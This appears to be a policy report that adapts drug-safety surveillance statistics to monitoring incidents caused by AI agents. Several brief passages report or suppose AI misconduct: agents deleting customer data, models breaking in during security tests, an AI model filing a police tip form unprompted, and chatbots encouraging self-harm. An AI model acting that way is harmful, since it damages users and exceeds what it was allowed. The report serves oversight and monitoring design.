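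Researchers often ignore such warnings. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 100 published analyses in which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, reactions or comparators, and 32% gave no threshold. It also describes a false alarm that linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the fatal nerve disease ALS. An FDA investigation and later studies found no increased risk. All four authors work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer public alarms, but the statin case supports their point. An open database of reports about AI agents would probably produce similar false alarms.

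### A news story adds 30 reports

Now suppose a newspaper describes how agent A erased a shop's customer records, and 30 more users then report deletions, although the agent's behavior has not changed.

| Measure | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| ROR, with 95% interval | 4.92 (2.62 to 9.22) | 17.2 (11.5 to 25.9) |
| IC, with lower end | 1.89 (0.91) | 3.12 (2.61) |

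All three measures rise sharply and also look more certain. The interval for the odds ratio is now narrower relative to the ratio itself, because the formula accounts only for chance and not for why people report. It would still be a mistake to discard the new reports, because some of these users may have lost data months earlier and only now learned where to report it. The extra reports may give a better idea of how many deletions there have been, but they are not evidence that deletions have become more common.

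In drug safety, this effect is called notoriety bias, and it can spread to similar products. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a statin that caused severe muscle damage, reports of the same injury with other statins also increased. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies have found notoriety matters less for detecting signals than people once thought. They suggest tracking the ratio over time and comparing it before and after the publicity. For agents, the form should ask for the dates of both the deletion and the report. If most of the 30 deletions happened before the story, the agent probably hasn't changed.

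The organisation that collects the reports can itself cause publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories. The post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

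### Masking and duplicates

Publicity about one product can also hide a fault in another, an effect called masking. Suppose the newspaper had written about a rival, agent B, and prompted 400 reports that agent B had deleted data. The other agents would then have 460 deletion reports out of 10,000, or 4.6%. Agent A's share would still be 3%, so its PRR would fall from 4.8 to 0.65 and it would no longer trigger an alert. Analysts can check for masking by removing the dominant product's reports and recalculating the PRR.

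A product's own reports can have the same effect. If 800 users complained that agent A was slow, the share of its reports that involve deletion would fall from 3% to 1%, and the ratio would drop to 1.6, below the threshold. Drug databases are somewhat protected from this because they collect suspected reactions, whereas a public form for agents might attract complaints of every kind. A regulator would need to count complaints about speed or price separately.

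Duplicate reports can trigger a false alert. For a little-used agent, three reports of one event, such as the deletion of the furniture shop's database, could be enough. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, there is no agreed best way to find duplicates, and some usually remain after the data are cleaned. They recommend checking for duplicates again when reading the individual cases.

### Differences in use

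*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (Liang, 2025) applied the reporting odds ratio to 36,225 reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. After adjustment for age, sex and weight, gemfibrozil (174), lovastatin (97) and simvastatin (85) had the highest ratios. Doctors already knew that all three drugs could injure muscle, so the result is reassuring, although statins taken alongside gemfibrozil probably account for much of its ratio.

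Other results are harder to interpret. The epilepsy drug levetiracetam had a ratio of 11, but seizures alone can break down muscle. The dementia drug donepezil had a ratio of 8.9, but people with dementia are more likely to fall and lie immobile, which can also cause the injury. Specialists call this confounding by indication, because the condition that led to the prescription also raises the risk of the harm. The drug may still contribute to that harm. A study of older people in Ontario found that 0.06% of those starting donepezil went to hospital with rhabdomyolysis within 30 days, compared with 0.02% of those starting similar dementia drugs.

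The equivalent for agents is the type of work they do. An agent that only books flights has no customer database to delete. Suppose agent A mostly manages databases. Of the 9,600 reports about other agents, 2,000 are about agents that also mostly manage databases, and those 2,000 include 56 of the 60 deletions. Compared with only those agents, agent A has a PRR of 3% / 2.8%, or about 1.1, so its high ratio against all other agents came from the kind of work it does.

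In medicine, *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested a similar idea by comparing each drug only with others in its therapeutic area. Hammad and colleagues describe a case where a narrower comparison helped. SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, first seemed to be linked to kidney injury, but the alert disappeared when researchers compared them with suitable alternative treatments, and later studies supported the drugs.

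But a narrow comparison can also hide a real harm. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that if a cancer drug damages the heart, comparing it only with other cancer drugs may hide this, because many of them damage the heart too. Likewise, if most database agents ran on one faulty model, comparing them with one another would hide the fault. Regulators should therefore compare each agent with all other agents first and use the narrower comparison as a second check.

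### How well the methods find known harms

Researchers test these methods on reference sets, which are lists of drug–event pairs, some with an established link and others with none. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 165 pairs with a link and 234 without, covering kidney injury, liver injury, heart attacks and gastrointestinal bleeding. The study applied the ROR and the IC to more than 21 million reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, and repeated each analysis on different selections of the data.

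| Reports included (ROR) | True pairs missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, suspected drugs only | 36% | 7% |
| From health professionals only | 43% | 6% |
| Serious cases only | 44% | 6% |
| Compared within therapeutic area | 52% | 17% |
| First five years after approval | 60% | 3% |
| Suspected and other drugs taken | 24% | 38% |

The basic analysis missed more than a third of the true pairs and wrongly flagged 7% of the false ones. Two in five pairs in this test were true, but the proportion is likely to be much smaller in a real database. If 2% of 10,000 pairs were true, the same error rates would give about 130 correct alerts and 715 false ones.

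The ROR and the IC gave very similar results, so the choice of reports mattered much more than the choice of formula. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarises a European research project, concludes that regulators can choose whichever statistic is easiest to use, then set the threshold according to how early they want alerts and how many they can investigate.

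In Khouri and colleagues' study, almost 60% of the pairs produced an alert in some analyses and none in others, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could often find it. Khouri and colleagues recommend publishing the plan in advance and reporting several analyses. The number of analyses that produced an alert also helped distinguish true pairs from false ones, since the median true pair triggered an alert in five of the seven analyses and the median false pair in none. Results for the first five years were poor, and more than half the pairs had too few reports from that period to calculate an odds ratio. This is discouraging for agents, which may never stay on the market that long.

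Even these results may be too favourable. Once a regulator confirms a harm, doctors look for it and report it more, so a test that includes those later reports partly measures how well a method finds harms that are already known. To avoid this, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, took 62 harms that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, along with 75 pairs of unrelated drugs and events, and calculated DuMouchel's measure from the reports available at earlier dates. They scored it by how often it ranked a true pair above an unrelated one, where guessing would score 50%. The score was 81% with data up to the third quarter of 2013, 77% with data up to the end of 2011 and 70% with data up to the end of 2007.

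The method gave some advance warning, but a regulator using the usual threshold of 2 would have missed much of it. Even with the latest data, the median true harm had a shrunken ratio of only 1.65, so at least half of the 62 harms fell below the threshold. Another test on FDA reports, in *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm*, had weaker results. On reports from 2004 to 2009, the standard Bayesian measures ranked true pairs above false ones 60–67% of the time, depending on the measure and the reference set.

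Better tests of these methods are becoming possible. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 110,823 drug–event pairs from European product information, along with the date each harm was added. About a quarter of the pairs were identified after approval. AI agents have no comparable archive of confirmed harms, so a regulator that applied these methods to them could not measure how many harms it missed.

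### What agent data would need

No published study appears to have applied the PRR, the ROR or the IC to AI incident reports. The nearest work, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), instead tests whether one group of users appears too often among the reports about a single system. Suppose small businesses make up 20% of an agent's users but 35% of its reports, which is 1.75 times their share. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their true risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

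The test runs continuously as reports arrive. On mortgage decisions and real vaccine reports, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that first revealed them. But unlike the ordinary ratios, it requires knowing who uses the system. Someone also has to choose the figure of 1.25 using evidence or judgement from outside the reports.

To compare agents with one another, a regulator would first need many more reports. VigiBase held over 33 million by January 2025, according to *Dysesthesia associated with GLP-1 agonist therapies*, while the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Analysts run these methods on drug databases with as few as 500 reports, but AI incidents are spread over so many systems and kinds of harm that few combinations would reach even three reports. A regulator could start with broad groups of agents and a few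 distinctive events. Drug analysts have most success with serious conditions that are rare but often caused by a medicine when they do occur, so for agents, unauthorised payments would be a better starting point than wrong answers.

The entries would also have to cover similar numbers of instances. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Together, these entries covered somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Some described one person and others summarised a company's statement about its users, but a two-by-two table would count each entry once.

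News stories are a poor substitute for reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for late news coverage didn't raise it much. They tested trends over time, so the result doesn't directly show that comparisons between products would fail. But Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour dramatic events reported in English, and a ratio calculated from them could easily reflect which companies journalists write about.

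Reports would need common codes for harms, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also argues, and an agreed way to name the product. Drug analysts often group brands by active ingredient. For example, two blood pressure medicines, Benicar and Tribenzor, gained a warning about the same bowel disease in July 2013. Benicar's only active ingredient is olmesartan, which Tribenzor combines with two others, so Harpaz and colleagues inferred that olmesartan was responsible. Similarly, if several agents built on one model all had high ratios for deletion, investigators would look at the model first. If only one did, they would start with its own software and instructions.

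### Organised and automated false reports

The news story tripled agent A's ratio by adding 30 reports, and a simple program could file 30 false ones in seconds. A competitor might do this to damage agent A. Agent A's developer could hide the deletions by filing hundreds of trivial complaints about its own product, or by falsely reporting deletions by a rival's agent. An AI model could also file false reports without anyone intending it to. The Anthropic model that filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form could just as well have found and filled in an incident form.

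The statistics offer little protection against a flood of false reports. Shrinkage discounts ratios that rest on only a few reports, so it would barely change a ratio inflated by many false ones. Dai and colleagues show how to convert a ratio into an estimate of true harm even when some reports are false, provided that people who suffered the harm are more likely to report it than people who didn't. An organised campaign could violate that condition by making people who weren't harmed more likely to report than people who were.

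Regulators would have to check whether reports refer to real runs. Each report could include the agent's run number, and the developer could confirm that the run existed without judging whether it did any harm. The regulator would then calculate each ratio twice, once with all reports and once with only the confirmed ones. If an alert came entirely from unconfirmed reports, staff would look for signs of an organized reporting campaign before investigating the agent.

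Using only the confirmed reports would be risky. When Khouri and colleagues kept only reports from health professionals, which are a rough equivalent of confirmed reports, false alerts fell slightly but the share of true pairs missed rose from 36% to 43%. Bystanders usually have no run number, and a developer could hide a fault by failing to confirm genuine runs. The regulator should therefore keep the unconfirmed reports and occasionally check a developer's logs itself.

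## Counting use and testing whether harm is rising

Suppose an agent caused 20 incidents in 1 million tasks in January and 60 incidents in 6 million tasks in June. More people suffered harm in June, but the rate halved from 20 incidents per million tasks to 10. A regulator needs to know both the total harm and the rate, and cannot work out either from ratios based on reports alone.

Driverless cars show the same pattern. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in the US road safety regulator's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They could calculate this because companies must report such crashes, and because an industry association and Waymo, the largest operator, publish mileage. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI agents.

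### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance is a systematic search of records for harm. It avoids the main weakness of spontaneous reports, because a hospital admission goes into the records whether or not anyone suspects a drug. The same records also show how many people took the drug.

The FDA's Sentinel system, which Congress called for in 2007, mainly searches insurance claims, along with some electronic health records. Claims show patients' diagnoses, the prescriptions they filled and when they went to hospital. Insurers and health systems keep the records on their own computers, in a shared format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends them all the same program. Each runs it and returns summary counts, so the FDA can study many millions of patients without holding their records.

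The Vaccine Safety Datalink links the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with health organisations that record vaccinations, clinic visits and hospital stays. It pioneered near real-time monitoring with weekly data feeds, according to *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015). An early project combined files from eight health plans each week to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for teenagers. In 2008 the Datalink helped show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many fever-related seizures in toddlers as separate injections.

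Both systems compare the observed number of harms with the number expected if the product were harmless. Suppose 35 in every 100,000 people develop a condition in an ordinary year. If 100,000 people are vaccinated, about 4 of them will develop it within six weeks by coincidence. Analysts adjust that figure for age, sex and other differences, then count the cases in the same six weeks. They can also estimate the expected number from people who received a different vaccine, or from the same people at other times.

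### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

Suppose a statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. If analysts run it every week as data accumulate, each week gives random variation another chance to trigger one. For a standard test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and more checks raise it further.

The usual remedy is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near real-time vaccine monitoring systems, mostly American, and found that its Poisson version was the most common test. The Poisson distribution describes how often independent, rare events occur. If the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing c events is e^(−μ) × μ^c / c!. If the product multiplies the risk by R, the expected number becomes Rμ. Dividing the probability of the data under the higher risk by their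 probability under the normal risk gives

e^((1 − R)μ) × R^c

The test uses the value of R that fits the data best, which is c/μ. Taking the logarithm then gives

LLR = expected − observed + observed × ln(observed/expected)

This applies only when the observed number exceeds the expected number. Otherwise, the statistic is zero. If analysts expected 4 cases and observed 11,

LLR = 4 − 11 + 11 × ln(11/4) = 4.13

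The data are therefore about 62 times as probable if the vaccine multiplies the risk by 2.75 as they are if it has no effect. To decide whether that justifies an alarm, analysts compare 4.13 with a critical value, chosen so that the whole period of monitoring has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The critical value depends on how long they plan to keep looking, measured by the total number of events they would expect from a harmless product. These values come from Kulldorff and Silva:

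| Monitoring ends when the expected total reaches | Critical value | Does 4.13 raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.63 | Yes |
| 100 | 3.95 | Yes |
| 250 | 4.11 | Yes, just |
| 300 | 4.14 | No, just |

Longer monitoring gives more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. Analysts must therefore set the length of monitoring in advance, because choosing it after seeing the data would let them make an alarm appear or disappear.

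Repeated checks make the test less sensitive at any given moment. With 4 expected cases, a single test at the 5% level would raise an alarm at 9 cases, whereas MaxSPRT with a limit of 20 needs 11. At that limit, MaxSPRT has a 92% chance of eventually detecting a doubled risk, but only a 45% chance of detecting a 50% increase. Raising the limit to 100 gives it a 98% chance of detecting the 50% increase, but detection takes longer.

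The basic test can also raise an alarm after a single case if that case comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva therefore suggest requiring a minimum of three to six cases before an alarm. This prevents very early false alarms, which permits a lower critical value. With a limit of 20 and a true doubling of risk, requiring three cases increased the chance of detection from 92% to 94% and slightly shortened the average wait.

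MaxSPRT assumes that the expected number is correct. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption using health records from the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign. Every month for nine months, the study checked for an increase in 93 conditions that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm would be false. It used two methods, one that took expected rates from the previous year and one that compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times.

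| Correction | False alarms, previous year's rates | False alarms, same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Correction for bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

When the previous year's rates were the baseline, errors in that baseline caused more false alarms than repeated checking did. The correction for bias estimated the baseline's likely error from the errors found for other conditions the vaccine doesn't cause. In simulations, the correction often also made the test miss more real harms. Comparing people with themselves worked well without it, but Schuemie and colleagues point out that they could not have known this without checking such conditions.

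### Rofecoxib

Active surveillance might have revealed the heart risks of rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, much sooner. Regulators approved the drug in 1999 for arthritis and other pain. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the difference was at first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. The label gained a warning in April 2002. In September 2004 another trial found more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on a placebo after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

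Spontaneous reports were unlikely to reveal this harm because few doctors would blame a painkiller for an older patient's heart attack. Researchers who search records can find an increase in a common illness even if no individual case looks suspicious.

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) ran MaxSPRT on old records from nine American health plans to simulate monitoring the drugs at the time. It covered five drug-harm pairs with a known link and two with no known link, and rofecoxib was among the drugs studied. The test detected four of the five known harms, 13 to 39 months after the simulated monitoring began, and raised no false alarms. Rofecoxib was launched in May 1999, so the same delay would have put an alarm between June 2000 and August 2002, at least two years before the drug was withdrawn.

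*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from British records using different methods. The study compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, and also with themselves in earlier months. It then repeated both analyses using only the data available at the end of each of the first five years after launch. The comparison with patients' own earlier months first showed an increased risk after two years, and the comparison with other users did so after three.

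The three-year result is more convincing than the two-year result. Use of a new drug grows after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it in recent months than in earlier ones even if it is harmless. This probably inflated the two-year estimate, which put the risk at almost four times normal, compared with 1.8 times over the whole period. The yearly analyses used ordinary 95% intervals without a MaxSPRT-style correction, but both results would still hold after correcting for five checks. Hindsight was a larger advantage than the missing correction, because the researchers already knew which drug and harm to examine.

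The clinical trials also provided enough evidence for an earlier warning. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx* describes an analysis that pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants, adding each trial in the order it finished. By December 2000, nearly four years before the withdrawal, 21 trials were complete and their combined data already gave strong cause for concern.

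Earlier testing might therefore have saved two years or more, but only if someone had acted on the result. The first trial's fivefold difference in heart attacks was not conclusive, because people could still dispute whether naproxen was a fair baseline. AI developers will be able to make similar arguments if an agent looks worse than the regulator's baseline.

### What to count for an agent

Tasks are only one possible unit of exposure for an agent. Others suit different harms.

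| Unit | Useful for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Harm per job that a user requests | One task may be a short email and another a week of bookkeeping |
| Hours of running | Harm from long periods without supervision | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Tool calls | Errors that can happen at any step | A redesign can change the number of steps per task |
| Actions with real-world effects | Deletions, payments and messages | Developers may disagree about which actions count |

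The choice of denominator can reverse the result. Suppose an agent runs a million tasks with ten tool calls each and wrongly deletes data 20 times. A new version runs another million tasks with 20 calls each and wrongly deletes data 30 times. The error rate has risen by half per task but fallen by a quarter per tool call. A developer could truthfully advertise an improvement even though customers lost more data for the same amount of work.

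For example, Anthropic's first review for break-ins by its own models found three, or about one in 47,000 test runs. A much broader later scan confirmed four, or about one in 120 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts probably gave a model little opportunity to break into anything, so the second rate is almost useless for judging how risky the tests were.

Regulators should choose the unit for counting use before they see the results, and match it to the harm. They could count all payments that agents make when tracking wrong payments, and commands that delete or overwrite data when tracking data loss. Tasks are the best general unit because they are closest to what a customer wants done, but developers should report them by type so that millions of easy tasks don't hide the few dangerous ones. Counting only actions such as deletions and purchases would miss some harms, because an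 agent can also leak a secret or give disastrous advice.

Current public data don't allow these calculations. Mengesha and colleagues note that usage data are unavailable for most kinds of AI harm. OpenAI has published how many people use ChatGPT each week and what share of them show signs of suicidal planning, which allows rough estimates for chatbots. But the number of weekly users is a poor measure of agent activity, since one person may start a single short task while another keeps several agents running all day.

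Developers can count much more than they publish. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with its Claude models by similarity and uses Claude to label the groups. Dai and colleagues point out that Clio covers whole batches of conversations, whereas a reporting system receives only what people choose to send. A similar tool could estimate how many agent tasks involve databases, payments or medical records, which would provide the denominators that incident reports lack. It would be less reliable for counting harms, because a transcript may end before anyone discovers the damage.

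If developers supplied good counts, monitoring could be much faster for popular agents than for medicines. Suppose an update doubles the incident rate of the agent that ran 6 million tasks in June, from its normal 10 per million tasks to 20. MaxSPRT, with a limit of 20 expected incidents and a minimum of three, would have a 94% chance of detecting the change. When it did, the alarm would come after about 660,000 tasks on average, or a little over three days. An agent that runs 2,000 tasks a day would take about 11 months to reach that number.

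That assumes someone records each incident promptly. Vaccine analysts can't complete their count until the six weeks after an injection have passed, and the wait for an agent depends on the harm. A failed login appears in the logs at once, but a customer may not notice a missing invoice until the end of the tax year. Regulators should therefore compare groups of tasks that have had the same time for problems to emerge, because otherwise the newest version will look safer than it is.

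### Testing which users suffer more harm

An agent's average rate of harm can fall while harm to one group of users rises. Dai and colleagues designed a running test that can find such groups from reports if someone knows each group's share of users. The test doesn't need the total number of users or tasks. This could make it easier to adopt, since a developer might publish shares even if it considered total use a trade secret.

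One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose small businesses make up 20% of an agent's users, and a regulator wants an alarm if they file more than 1.5 times their share of reports, which is 30%. The regulator starts with an imaginary pound and bets on who files each report. In a simplified form with a fixed stake, a report from a small business multiplies the money by 1.7, and any other report multiplies it by 0.7. If small businesses file exactly 30% of reports, the average multiplier is

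0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1

The bet is then fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one pound into 20, however often anyone checks. A regulator who raises an alarm only when the total reaches 20 pounds therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Dai and colleagues' method also adjusts the stake based on earlier reports.

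If small businesses actually filed half of all reports, the total would typically reach 20 pounds after about 34 reports. To test ten groups at once with the same overall chance of a false alarm, the regulator would set the target at 200 pounds. Reaching that target would take about 61 reports, less than twice as many as for one group.

Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group that filed more than twice its share of reports. All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month the vaccine was authorised for children aged 12 to 15. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. As with rofecoxib,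 the researchers knew which harm to look for. Someone monitoring reports at the time would first have needed a reason to focus on myocarditis, although doctors were already publishing individual cases in early 2021.

Their second experiment used 183,000 refused mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated which applicants would have complained, to find groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. The groups that the betting version picked out first had true rates of such refusals 65% to 98% above average, so its alarms were well founded. It needed an average of 403 to 638 reports with a low threshold of 1.2 times a group's share, and 4,629 to 16,425 with a threshold of 1.8, depending on who complained.

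A faster version of the test sometimes gave poor results. In one scenario, where applicants with the weakest finances complained most, the first group it identified had a true risk only 5% above average. The test correctly found groups that complained a lot, but how often a group complained was a poor measure of harm. A regulator using it for agents would need to investigate a sample of each group's reports before concluding that the agent treated that group worse.

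The test doesn't show whether an agent is becoming more dangerous overall. If harm doubled for every group, each group's share of the reports would stay the same and the test would not raise an alarm. To detect an overall increase, regulators need estimates of both total harm and total use.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues start with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. For agents, the question might be "Among small businesses that let an agent edit their customer database, how many lose records because of the agent each year?" Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They use direct measurements if they can, combinations of partial sources if they can't, and expert judgement if neither is available. They give no estimate if the experts' range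 covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Comparing the two trends puts the harm into one of four categories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring closely |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
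| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue current measures |

The agent at the start of this section would count as "mitigating", even though its incidents tripled. Trends are practical to use because a constant bias cancels out. If people report 5% of incidents in both years, reports will rise or fall in proportion to incidents. But if a news story raises the reported share to 10% in the second year, harm will appear to double even if the number of incidents stays the same.

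The main case study asks how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when American users sought support for it. No source gave a direct count, so Mengesha and colleagues built one in three steps:

- They estimated that weekly American users of chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic.
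- They assumed that 0.15% of users in any week had a relevant conversation, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- They used OpenAI's evaluations to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
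| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

To allow for uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random combinations within those margins. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the combinations, "escalating" in 9.8% and unclassifiable in the rest. When they applied the same method to driverless cars, the result was "mitigating" in 91%, because official crash reports are much better evidence.

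The self-harm result depends even more on OpenAI than those percentages suggest. The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the share of undesirable responses, so an error in the number of users affects both trends and cancels out. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, extended to every other chatbot. OpenAI also ran those evaluations on challenging conversations, so the 60% share of undesirable responses may be too high for ordinary ones. If so, the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 is probably too high too.

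The averages could also hide a problem among teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for companion apps, which tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. OpenAI's figures are weak evidence about those apps.

Despite these weaknesses, the exercise shows which number to ask for next. An independent assessment of a random sample of conversations from several companies would improve the estimate far more than another hundred news stories. The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported.

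### Missing baselines

Before testing whether an agent causes too much harm, regulators have to decide how much harm to expect. Health records show how often people had heart attacks before rofecoxib was introduced, but there is no comparable history of agents wrongly deleting customer databases.

A mistake in the baseline can easily change the result. With 11 incidents and 4 expected, MaxSPRT gives 4.13, which is enough for an alarm in most of the monitoring plans in the table above. If the correct expected number is 6, the statistic drops to 1.67, well below the threshold. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives critical values for a version of the test that allows for uncertainty in the expected number. This version would help a regulator that had a few months of earlier data, but not one that had no baseline at all.

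There are several possible baselines for agents:

- An earlier version of the same agent is easy to compare if users and tasks stay similar, though frequent updates keep restarting the count.
- Human workers doing the same job show whether the agent makes the work safer or more dangerous, but few companies record how often their staff delete the wrong file.
- The same customers before they adopted the agent are a fairer comparison than different customers, for the same reason that comparing vaccinated people with themselves worked well.
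- Customers chosen at random to receive an update later are probably the best option, because the two groups differ only by chance.

The last option, random assignment, is easier with AI agents than with drugs already on sale. Doctors decide who gets a drug, and sicker patients may receive it more often. A developer can release an update to a random tenth of customers and compare them with the rest for a week before releasing it to everyone. Regulators could require this for changes that give an agent access to money or let it delete data. The comparison wouldn't detect a harm that both versions cause equally often.

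Whichever baseline they choose, regulators should also test harms that the agent can't cause, as Schuemie and colleagues did with bruised toes. If businesses that adopt an agent also seem to have more broken laptops, they are probably growing or recording problems more carefully. An apparent increase in lost data among the same businesses would then be weaker evidence that the agent causes data loss.

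### Who may search the logs

Sentinel offers a good model for keeping data private. A regulator could send each developer the same query, such as how many agents deleted more than 1,000 records last month and how many had permission to delete any. Developers would run it on their own logs and return only the totals. The regulator wouldn't need to hold millions of private conversations, and developers wouldn't have to share trade secrets with one another.

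The insurers that run Sentinel's queries don't make the drugs they are checking, but an AI developer would be searching for faults in its own product. It could define a deletion narrowly, leave out some logs or make an honest mistake. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests missed a whole set of runs. Someone independent therefore needs access to the logs, at least to repeat a sample of the queries. METR's investigators had such access at OpenAI, but for only six days and after a serious incident. For routine monitoring, independent reviewers would need permanent access and the right to report a discrepancy without the developer's approval.

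Other companies' records would provide a second check. Banks record payment disputes, and hosting companies record businesses' requests to restore deleted databases. Like insurance claims, these records exist whether or not anyone suspects an agent. If the restoration requests also included an agent identifier, a regulator could compare the number of restored databases with the number of deletions the developer reported. These records would also cover some agents built on downloaded models, which leave no logs with a developer.

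Independent records would cover only harms that end in something such as a disputed payment or a restored backup. Vaccine monitoring also has gaps, and Leite found that delays in receiving data could make near real-time systems impractical. A reasonable first step would be to monitor two or three harms that other companies already record, starting with unauthorised payments and lost data. Regulators could then check how closely developers' counts matched the outside records before relying on those counts for harms that only developers can see.

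## Products that change after approval

A drug's molecule stays the same, so reports from its first and tenth years on sale concern the same substance. An agent can change every week. The developer of its underlying model may release a new version, the company that built the agent may rewrite its instructions, and a customer may connect it to a payment system, all without changing the agent's name. A count of its incidents then combines reports about several different products. AI medical devices are the closest existing test of how to monitor software like this, because makers update them after the FDA authorises them, and reports of harm involving them go into MAUDE, the ordinary device database.

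### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A device maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects what the device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that the maker wants to retrain several times a year, so since 2022 US law has allowed predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

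The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, gives a plan three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests an update must pass and how users will hear about it.
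- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

The maker sets the pass marks in advance and must not release an update that fails them. It also compares each update with the original device and the latest version. Suppose a tool finds 90% of tumours, and each update is allowed to lose up to one percentage point. If each update were compared only with the version before it, ten updates could lower that to 80%. Comparing each update with the original as well would keep it from falling below 89%.

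The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with invented devices.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection kept within a set margin | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
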